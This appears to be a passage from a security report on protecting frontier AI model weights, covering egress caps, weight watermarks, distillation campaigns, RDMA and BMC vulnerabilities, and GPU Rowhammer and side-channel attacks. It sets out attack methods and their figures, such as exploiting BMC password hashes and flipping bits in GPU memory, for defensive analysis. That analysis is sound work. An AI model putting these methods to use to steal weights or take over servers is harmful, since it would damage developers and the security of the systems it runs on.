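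Text compresses well, which helps developers limit outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes setting the strictest limits for the most capable models. A less capable gateway model would send questions to the stronger one, receive very short answers, and write the full reply for the user. The proposal assumes that weights are generally harder to compress than text. Brown and colleagues' results weaken that assumption somewhat, because a thief who can repair the copy doesn't need every weight to arrive intact.

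The cap also conflicts with training one model at several sites. The sites usually have to exchange gradients, and a full gradient contains one number for every weight, so for the trillion-weight model at 16 bits it is also two terabytes. If the cap kept the weights from leaving for half a year, a single exchange would take just as long, and a run needs thousands. Engineers could compress the gradients or exchange them less often, but they would have to reduce the traffic enormously.

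Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that separate sites could carry out reinforcement learning and exchange gradients by drive once a day. They accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under these rules and ask for other ideas.

It isn't clear how close any developer is to this standard. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites a 2025 publication by Anthropic in support of egress limits, but an outsider would need to know the size and scope of a company's limit to judge how much protection it gives.

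There is better evidence that some developers now accept delays to improve security. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month, partly to improve protection against weight theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a pretraining delay of at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says that delay was to improve safety guardrails, so it is unclear whether this was the same delay.

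### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder theft or make it easier to trace. The first was extra training to make the weights less predictable from one another, which made them only 3–10% harder to compress. That would add about a day to the 11.6-day theft in the earlier example.

The second idea, which they credit to Buck Shlegeris, is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. This is possible because some layers use two blocks of weights, *Q* and *K*, only through their product, *Q*ᵀ*K*. The developer can choose any invertible matrix *O* and replace the blocks with *Q*′ = (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q* and *K*′ = *OK*. The product stays the same:

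*Q*′ᵀ*K*′ = *Q*ᵀ*O*⁻¹*OK* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

If the developer picks a new *O* every few minutes, fragments stolen at different times won't fit together. But the product doesn't change, so the thief can use it as a common reference to realign them. The team realigned one layer and recovered its performance after a few dozen training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence might slow a thief down, but the researchers don't consider it sufficient by itself.

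The third idea was a forensic watermark, which might show where a stolen copy came from, though it can't stop a theft. The developer slightly increases some secretly chosen weights and decreases others, in a pattern that encodes a 128-bit message, such as when and in which data centre the copy was made. Anyone who knows the positions and the pattern can multiply the suspect weights by the pattern and add up the results, which mostly cancel out unless the model contains the message.

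Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single accelerator. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues therefore consider watermarks the most attractive of the three defences, and the short computing time does make them easy to recommend.

However, the team didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately, or whether it would survive the extreme compression described earlier in the paper followed by the billion-token repair. The second test seems a natural one, because the thief would be discarding most of the detail in the weights anyway. The owner also needs access to the suspect weights to read the message. Getting access is easy if the thief publishes the model, but much harder if an intelligence agency keeps it on its own servers.

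### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking in, because training the new model requires only the original's answers. The new model reproduces some of the original's abilities but does not copy its weights. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled this way typically do much worse than the original.

An egress cap is almost useless against distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the company sells. A billion tokens of text take up about 4.5 gigabytes, less than 1/400 the size of the trillion-weight model.

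In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

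According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models step-by-step reasoning.

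People disagree about whether to call this kind of distillation theft. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, report the official position that the companies copied intellectual property. But the agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are reportedly* notes that it isn't illegal in itself. The more specific complaint is that the companies broke the providers' terms of use and hid who they were. That is a serious accusation, but it is quite different from breaking into a data centre and copying the model weights.

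How much the companies gained is also uncertain. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million excludes the true cost of the data it obtained this way. Leading developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a few billion cannot have supplied most of these models' general training text. Post-training datasets are far smaller, however, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning could matter a great deal there. The agencies' claim is therefore more plausible for reasoning and programming skills than for the models as a whole. Outsiders would need the query records to determine how much distillation contributed.

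Providers can look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Some legitimate customers also run automated agents around the clock, so these signs will produce false alarms. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks. They also suggest that providers quietly give suspected distillers shorter reasoning or answers from a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse service without knowing it. Distillers may notice before honest customers do, because the agencies say some distillers already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

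Distillation can also make copied abilities impossible to recall. TechRadar lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that the agencies say benefited from distillation, and anyone can download Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot says the model still trails the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, so stealing those models' weights would give a thief abilities that Kimi K3 lacks.

### The record of known thefts

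The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Later reports haven't clearly changed that. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper from around the start of October 2026, contrasted the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases of weight theft, but didn't identify any of those thefts.

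Recent prosecutions concern secrets other than model weights. In September 2026, a US judge sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking trade secrets about the company's chips and computing clusters. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* doesn't include weights in its list of the stolen material. In October, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*).

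The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that stole a model could use it privately for years. Several of RAND's experts thought that most such attacks stay secret. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep quiet. Criminals, however, often publish samples of stolen data to put pressure on the victim, and they might well boast about stealing a frontier model. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence about criminal gangs than about intelligence agencies.

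Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' China committee, has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights. He also asked what security measures they use against such attempts. According to Alper, the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

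## The cluster network and its management systems

An egress cap doesn't affect traffic between machines inside a facility. Cluster designers keep that traffic fast partly by leaving out protections that ordinary networks have. Administrators control the machines through a separate management network, and an intruder who gets into that network can do even more damage.

### How one machine reads another's memory

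Normally, data arriving at a server goes through the operating system, which copies it into memory and passes it to a program. A firewall on the server can check the data on the way. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) skips the operating system and lets the network card read and write the server's memory directly.

*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a control path and a data path. On the control path, a program asks the operating system to open a connection and register a block of memory, receives a key for that block, and sends the key and the block's address to a partner on another machine. On the data path, the partner's network card sends a request containing the key and address, the receiving card checks the key, and the data moves without the operating system taking part.

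Anyone with a valid key and address can therefore read or overwrite that memory without logging in, as *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains. A key might leak, or a programmer might register too large a block. The operating system can record that a program opened a connection, but security software on the server doesn't see the data sent over that connection, so a theft could go unnoticed.

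Supercomputers had this weakness before AI clusters did. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* describes the key system as suitable for trusted scientific clusters but risky in public clouds, where strangers may share the hardware.

### Why inline inspection is impractical

An operator could instead inspect the network traffic, but would have very little time for each packet. At 100 gigabits per second, a new 4-kilobyte packet can arrive about every 0.33 microseconds. Wang and colleagues found that getting permission from a separate program on the same server takes 20 to 35 microseconds. If inspecting one packet took that long, another 60 to 110 could arrive in the meantime. A delay on one link can also slow the whole training run.

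A cluster with 10,000 such links could carry a petabit (a million gigabits) per second, and inspecting all that traffic might take a second system almost as large as the network. Even that system would have little basis for distinguishing stolen weights from gradients, because both look much like random numbers.

Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, a system that runs security checks in the network's switches, which already handle every packet. It verifies who sent a packet, enforces access rules and keeps logs, without slowing RDMA transfers. Knowing that one machine contacted another without a reason is probably more useful than seeing the numbers they exchanged.

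### Published attacks on the fabric

RDMA messages normally carry their keys unencrypted. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warned that an eavesdropper could read sensitive data and alter packets, and could inject malicious code if the packets contained part of a program. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated attacks on InfiniBand-based systems from inside the network and from connected servers. The researchers impersonated other machines, read or wrote memory without permission, and disrupted service.

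*NeVerMore* (2022) describes an attack that a user of the victim's machine can carry out without administrator rights. InfiniBand packets identify the connection they are going to but not the one they came from, which helps a forged packet pass as genuine. The attack worked even when IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, protected the connection, because IPsec protects data travelling between two machines and the attacker was already on one of them.

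In principle, an attacker could use a forged write to change a gradient before the machines average it. But these papers concern RDMA in general and storage systems, so they don't show how easily someone could do this to a real training run.

Slowing down another customer on the same network card takes less skill. Wang and colleagues had two customers share a card with about 2 megabytes of fast memory for connection records and similar data. The first customer was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second until the second opened 100 connections and sent tiny messages over them. The first customer's speed then fell to 3.3 gigabits per second, although total traffic was 38% of the link's capacity. The new connections had pushed the first customer's records out of the card's fast memory, so the card had to fetch them again for every packet.

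A training job that depended on that link would take almost 28 times as long for each exchange. Two existing tools for sharing bandwidth fairly still left the victim with a loss of 87–88%. The researchers' system, which limits how many connections each customer can open, cut the loss to 0.08%. A determined attacker can bypass its check, which runs inside the customer's own program, but a cruder limit in the operating system then applies. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their system as a way to contain resource use and don't claim it is a security boundary.

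NVLink, Nvidia's link between nearby accelerators, can leak information through timing, because one program's transfers slow down when another uses the same link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used such effects to identify which of 18 scientific and AI applications was running. They also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud.

The same team sent hidden messages between two accelerators at just over 70 kilobits per second, with an error rate of about 5%. At that speed, the two-terabyte model from the previous section would take more than seven years to copy, or about 165 days after 16-fold compression. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. The channel is much better suited to stealing passwords and keys than weights, and the attacker would still have to get the stolen data out of the data centre.

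### Encryption and partitions

SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises a report by the security company Lava, which found that AI fabrics are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. Operators can improve this, but their options differ between fabrics.

| Fabric | How operators separate users | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Partition keys, which determine which machines may communicate | None in the basic RDMA protocol; researchers have built prototypes |
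| Converged Ethernet (RoCE v2) | Virtual networks | None in the basic protocol; some network cards add it |
| NVLink | Separate groups of accelerators | Often none; Nvidia added it in newer chips for confidential computing |

*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that RoCE v2, the usual form of RDMA over Ethernet, leaves data and addressing information readable. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes network cards that encrypt RDMA traffic in hardware, using protocols such as Google's PSP, without adding work for the server's main processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) proposes encrypting traffic in programmable switches instead. Operators could then keep their existing network cards, but data would presumably still be readable on the cable from each server to its first switch.

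*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) adapts Slingshot, a supercomputer network fabric, for clusters shared by several customers. The adapted fabric controls who may use the RDMA network but does not encrypt the traffic.

Partitions restrict which machines can communicate, but customers may still share a network card's memory or an NVLink connection, so partitions may not stop the slowdown or timing attacks. An intruder who controls the software that configures the fabric can also change the partitions.

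### What a BMC can do

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps running when the server is switched off. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that a single BMC login gives access to the server's screen and keyboard, and control over its power, firmware and startup. An intruder with that login could restart a training server with their own operating system and read any unencrypted checkpoint on its disks, without a password for the original system.

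Some BMCs can also read a running server's memory. In 2019 researchers used an HPE controller to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. During training the weights are mostly in the accelerators' own memory, so this access may be more useful for stealing passwords than weights.

On many servers, an administrator can also control the BMC from the server's operating system, through an internal channel that requires no BMC password. This is a problem for bare-metal clouds, which rent out whole physical servers and give customers full control of them. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated that a customer could leave malicious BMC firmware on a server for the next customer. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls the attack Cloudborne. Moore reports that bare-metal providers now disable the internal channel.

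### Why implants survive a reinstallation

Malicious firmware in a BMC can survive all the usual repairs because the BMC stores its software on its own memory chip.

| Repair | Why the implant can remain |
|---|---|
| Reinstalling the operating system | This changes only the server's disks |
| Replacing the disks | The BMC's memory chip stays in place |
| Updating the BMC's firmware | The infected BMC carries out the update and reports the result |

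In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware in HPE controllers that could erase a server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the installation and remained on the controller. The surest remedy is to rewrite the chip with separate equipment or replace the board, which would take a long time across a large cluster.

Implants can also hide in UEFI, the firmware that starts the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker could plant one by renting a bare-metal server or taking over its BMC. They recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that the attacker can't alter and that checks firmware before it runs.

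That check may miss other ways of hiding malicious code in a BMC. Moore found that several generations of one vendor's controllers accepted a configuration file containing malicious commands and ran them at every start. A reset didn't remove the commands, and the firmware never changed, so it would presumably pass a signature check.

### The MegaRAC flaw

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software made by AMI. An attacker could forge part of a web request so that the BMC treated it as coming from its own server and skipped the login. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the highest possible severity score, 10.

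The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* lists Asus, ASRock, HPE, Gigabyte, NetApp, Lenovo and Siemens among the affected server makers. Some of their servers may not have been vulnerable. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), the flaw affected MegaRAC SPx 12.x before 12.7 and 13.x before 13.5.

On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Its notice doesn't name any victims, so it is unclear whether an AI facility was among them. The flaw was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue, but attackers had used BMCs before. Moore dates attacks through an older HPE flaw, and ransomware called JungleSec, to 2017 and 2018.

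Eclypsium warns that an attacker with administrator access could install malware, damage the hardware with excess voltage, or restart the server endlessly. If the attacker spread to thousands of servers, staff might have to visit each one. The Llama 3 run described earlier needed 2,048 servers at eight accelerators per server, so visiting each for ten minutes would take about 340 hours of work. Eclypsium sells BMC security products and has an interest in such warnings, but the controls it describes are ordinary BMC functions.

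### Exposed passwords and newer flaws

An older weakness is part of IPMI 2.0, a management protocol from 2004 that most BMCs support. Before a user logs in, the BMC sends back

*h* = HMAC(*K*, *s*)

where *K* is the account's password, *s* is session information that both sides know, and HMAC is a function that is practically impossible to reverse. An attacker can't calculate *K* from *h*, but can test guesses on their own computers until one produces the same *h*. The BMC sees no failed logins, so it has no reason to lock the account.

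Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) reachable from the public internet, of which 24,650 sent out a password hash before login. About a third of the passwords were recoverable using public word lists or predictable factory formats. Two of the servers belonged to an American provider of bare-metal GPU servers, which fixed the problem when Lava reported it.

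Those two servers still had factory passwords of ten random capital letters. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible passwords of this kind, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. With 16 letters, the same GPUs would need 26⁶ times as long, or about 35,000 years. Longer random passwords are therefore a simple and very effective defence against this flaw, although the protocol would still send out *h*.

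Moore, a co-founder of the network security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed security flaws in August 2026, 23 of them critical or high-risk. Most require a valid login to exploit, but he found four ways to get in without one, affecting three vendors' systems. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and others, along with OpenBMC, a shared open-source project. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some of the exposed devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had no password.

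According to Moore's slides, anyone could enter 23% of the BMCs and similar devices on the internet without a password, up from 2% before his findings. On company networks, the share rose from 8% to 29%. Network World reports a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to roughly a third on company networks, so the increase is less certain than the current level. More than a fifth of the devices in Moore's internet scan were decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, and without them his 23% would be close to 30%. The company figures come from ordinary companies, and a frontier laboratory's network may be better protected.

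Moore's evidence of actual attacks comes from older cases such as iLOBleed and the MegaRAC flaw. But finding BMC flaws may be getting easier. He used AI models to help analyse firmware from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. Some years earlier, NVIDIA's security researchers had found 18 vulnerabilities in one common BMC firmware and built nine working exploits, without access to its source code.

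### How one compromise can reach the whole cluster

The baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in a cluster often share a management network, and many run the same firmware. An attacker who takes control of one through a firmware flaw can use the same flaw against the others. Shared passwords make these further attacks easier, as do secret keys that some manufacturers put in every copy of their firmware.

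The job scheduler is even more convenient for an attacker, because its purpose is to start programs on every machine. Many AI clusters use Slurm, which came from supercomputing, and others use Kubernetes, which came from cloud computing. An intruder with full control of either could run a program across the cluster without breaking into the servers one by one.

Provisioning systems, which install operating systems on servers, have similar power. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, one such system. Someone with permission to set up a server could also send commands to its BMC, which should have required much higher privileges. A user of a shared cluster might have been able to use this flaw to leave malicious settings or firmware on a server for its next user.

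An attacker could also remove model weights through the management network, which IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists as one of the possible routes. An egress cap that covered only the main network would not limit data leaving this way.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving the management network the strictest protection in the facility. Moore advises operators to switch off IPMI where they can, disable the internal channel from the server, and put each BMC on its own virtual network so that one infected controller can't contact the others. He also recommends a separate network port for the BMC, because a configuration error can put it on the public internet when it shares a port with the server.

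These are conventional measures, and supercomputers need them too. Isolating the management network is probably a better first step than trying to inspect the fabric, because the management network carries far less traffic and administrators can tolerate some delay.

### Sharing a cluster between customers

Many clusters run jobs in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. Containers on a server usually share one operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a malicious program escape its container and reach the server or its other users. Virtual machines have separate operating systems and give stronger isolation, but they still depend on shared software and hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn about escapes from both but give no real example from an AI data centre.

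When a program finishes, the system may also leave its data in memory, marking the memory as free without erasing it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system doesn't clear an accelerator's memory before the next customer uses it, that customer may be able to read what the earlier customer left there, which could include weights or private data.

Clearing an accelerator's memory should take very little time. Nvidia's P100, an old accelerator, has 16 gigabytes of memory and can move 732 gigabytes per second, so overwriting all of it would take at least 22 milliseconds. It is harder to ensure that the system clears the memory every time, including after a crash or when several customers share one accelerator.

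Some conflicts remain even if the isolation works. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between the customer, the model's owner and the data centre's operator. For example, a hospital might want to run a company's model on patient records in a rented data centre. The hospital doesn't want the other two to see the records, and the company doesn't want anyone to copy or alter its weights. The operator wants to check that neither is running malicious code, but that may require access to things they want to keep private.

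Confidential computing can hide the records and weights from the operator, but this leaves the operator with less to inspect. A developer that owns its data centre and doesn't share it avoids most of this conflict, though it still has to protect its weights from its own administrators.

Researchers with approved projects have long shared supercomputers, but a commercial AI cloud may rent machines to competitors and to people it knows little about. AI data centres that serve the public also constantly receive outside requests, which give attackers another way in.

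### Links between training sites

Some developers train one model across several data centres because a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. They warn that such connections can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept or alter the traffic.

Encrypting these links should be easier than encrypting the fabric. Light takes about 5,000 microseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so a few more microseconds for encryption would hardly matter. Authenticated encryption would prevent an attacker on the cable from reading the gradients or altering them unnoticed.

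The attacker could still cut the cable, and sites that exchange gradients at every step would then have to wait or continue separately. Encryption also wouldn't stop an intruder at one site from sending bad gradients to the others over the legitimate connection. If the sites share administrator accounts or management software, the intruder may be able to take over the machines at every site. Separate accounts and management networks would limit the damage, but staff would have more systems to maintain.

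## Attacks on the accelerator chips

An attacker who can run a program on an accelerator may be able to corrupt memory that belongs to another program. Someone who gets close to the hardware can measure the signals it gives off or attach a probe to its wiring. Researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks on workstation cards, small devices and ordinary server processors, and there is much less evidence about the accelerators that train frontier models.

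### How Rowhammer flips bits

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row also slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program reads the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can cause this without permission to write to the damaged row, which may hold another user's data.

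Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. This workstation card has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also rent it out. Its memory refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and a bit flipped only if a program read a nearby row at least 12,300 times in that window.

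The memory chips contain a defence that detects heavily read rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it seemed to track only 16 rows at a time in each memory bank (a section of the chip). The team's program overwhelmed it by reading up to 24 rows in rotation. The program then read each row about 16,000 times per window, a third more than the minimum. That narrow margin may explain why the team found only eight bits that flipped after hammering four banks for about 30 hours each.

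### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

A common 16-bit format for weights has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number *f*. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *f*/1024)

A weight of 0.0625 is 2⁻⁴, so *e* is 11 (01011 in binary) and *f* is 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | New weight | Change |
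|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 | 0.1% larger |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 0.0664 | 6.25% larger |
| Top exponent bit | 4,096 | 65,536 times larger |

Most trained weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 makes a weight very large. A layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, and a single weight of 4,096 can dominate the sum.

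Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image-recognition models. Two hit the top exponent bit and, in the best case for the attacker, cut every model's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit the fraction bits listed in the first two rows of the table and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In this experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns using the card. The attacker found a weak bit in their own memory and then freed that memory, which the victim's software promptly reused for its weights. Each attempt placed a different weight on the weak bit, and eight attempts were usually enough to wreck a model.

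Large language models often use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. The top exponent bit is in the same position, so the same flip would turn 0.0625 into about 2 × 10³⁷. The GPUHammer experiments didn't cover such models, but a developer would probably notice the damage quickly. A subtle change would be harder to make, because the attacker can't choose which bits are weak.

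### From flipped bits to control of the server

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the card's page tables, which record where each program's data is physically stored, instead of the weights. The attacker's program could flip a bit in one of its own page-table entries to gain access to a page table, then edit that table to read or write anything in the card's memory. The researchers used this to copy cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also altered a single branch in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to zero. This left the stored weights intact, so a hash of the model file would not have detected the change.

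The attack also spread to the server that held the card. Servers can use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of their memory a device can reach. The IOMMU was switched on, but the attacker corrupted data that Nvidia's driver lets the card write, and gained full control of the machine. Google paid the team a bug bounty of $600.

Both attacks assumed the owner had left error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. On these cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and in the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. The GPUBreach paper found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised owners to switch it on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip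 attack*.

In August 2026 that advice turned out to be insufficient. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that earlier attacks had wasted much of their effort on decoy rows, which distract the memory's built-in defence. Their program read the important rows up to 6.6 times as often. They compare the result with GPUHammer, GPUBreach and two attacks by other teams, GeForge and GDDRHammer:

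| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte of an A6000, with ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the server, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the server, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the server, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the server, even with ECC on |

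With so many bit flips, two sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, this happened about once an hour. The card then stops every job and needs a reset, which could cause a cloud operator more than five hours of downtime a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reports itself as faulty and qualifies for a free replacement.

A double flip can also give the attacker control. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting the error, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table in the meantime. Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond, although this version works only with the IOMMU off. A triple flip is worse, because ECC can "correct" it to another wrong value without reporting an error. The team found one usable triple flip on the A6000, which let the attack work even with the IOMMU on.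 Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack then gained access to the card's memory in under two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this takeover on four models of card, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The team rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on ECC.

### Whether training accelerators are vulnerable

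Frontier developers train on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of the three studies by Lin's group produced a bit flip in this type of memory. GPUHammer failed on an Nvidia A100, and GPUThor failed on an A30 and on several newer cards with other kinds of memory.

HBM isn't necessarily immune, though. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 reads, not much higher than the A6000's threshold. The A100 may have a better built-in defence. Some newer memory also corrects single flips inside the chip, which makes an attack harder but also hides weak bits from researchers. Results can also change greatly with a better method. GPUThor got about 7,000 times as many flips from the same model of card as GPUHammer had a year earlier.

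The attacker also has to run code on the accelerator, which is easy in a cloud where customers take turns using the same one. A developer with its own cluster is exposed mainly through malicious packages and intruders, and intruders may have simpler ways to do damage.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members about Nvidia's newer advice. Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters more, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Monitoring helps but is imperfect because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple bit flip may not register at all. GPUThor favours stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often a program reads each row, but both would require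 new hardware.

### What power, timing and emissions reveal

A chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. Suppose a device multiplies a secret weight by a series of known inputs *x*ᵢ, and an attacker measures the power *p*ᵢ each time. For every possible weight *v*, the attacker can calculate how many 1s the binary product *vx*ᵢ would contain. The best estimate is the *v* that gives the highest value of

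corr(*p*ᵢ, number of 1s in *vx*ᵢ)

where corr is the correlation over all the inputs. The same currents produce electromagnetic emissions, so a small antenna can replace the power meter. Timing gives cruder information, mainly because larger layers take longer to run.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments with all three signals. It notes that the attacker generally needs the device in a laboratory, with probes and measuring equipment.

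The most successful attacks have been on small devices. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues used an electromagnetic probe to recover the layers and weights of small networks running on two microcontrollers. Péter Horváth and colleagues later extracted weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. Researchers at North Carolina State University recovered the design of the layers, but not the weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a small chip related to those in the company's data centres.

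Results on larger hardware are less detailed. Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues put a $3 magnetic sensor beside a desktop graphics card's power cable and worked out the structure of the neural network the card was running. The NVLink timing attack described earlier involved data-centre accelerators, but it needed a program on the same machine instead of an antenna.

None of these experiments comes close to reading a frontier model's weights from a data-centre accelerator. Such a chip processes thousands of weights at once, which makes their individual effects hard to separate, and engineers split a large model across many chips. An attacker who could recover 1,000 weights a second would still need about 32 years to recover a trillion. As with the NVLink channel, an encryption key is a more realistic target, and it might decrypt a stored copy of the whole model.

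### Shielded rooms and racks

Distance is the simplest protection against interception of emissions. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so it is 10,000 times weaker at 100 metres than at one metre. A facility that controls a wide strip of land around its building therefore has some protection.

A shielded room goes further by surrounding the equipment with a continuous layer of metal, in which the signal sets up currents that cancel most of it outside. Engineers express the reduction in decibels:

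*A* = 20 log₁₀(*E*_without / *E*_with)

where the two *E*s are the field strengths outside, without and with the shield. A 100-decibel shield weakens the field 100,000 times.

Any gap in the metal can defeat the shielding. Cooling air has to pass through metal honeycomb with channels too narrow for the radio waves, and power cables need filters because they can carry signals out. Fibre-optic cables are safer than copper for data. Builders can shield each rack instead of the whole hall, but then every rack needs its own vents, filters and door seals. This is awkward for AI racks because they need so much power and cooling.

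Shielding doesn't stop a malicious program on the server or a person inside the room. It makes most sense for a facility that has already dealt with problems that are cheaper to fix, such as management controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, and that expects a capable state to put receivers nearby.

### Chips altered before delivery

A hostile chip designer or factory could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, before the developer receives the chip. Barbaza and colleagues built one for a small AI device with Wi-Fi. The Trojan reads the weights from memory and leaks one byte in each Wi-Fi frame (a short burst of data) by slightly changing the frame's opening signal. The device still communicates normally, and an attacker within Wi-Fi range, perhaps 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes.

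The Trojan increased the design's use of logic circuits by only about 1%. Over a fast, stable connection, it could leak the largest model in the tests within two hours. If a model has *N* weights of *p* bits each and every frame carries *B* bytes, the theft takes

*N* × *p* / (8 × *B*)

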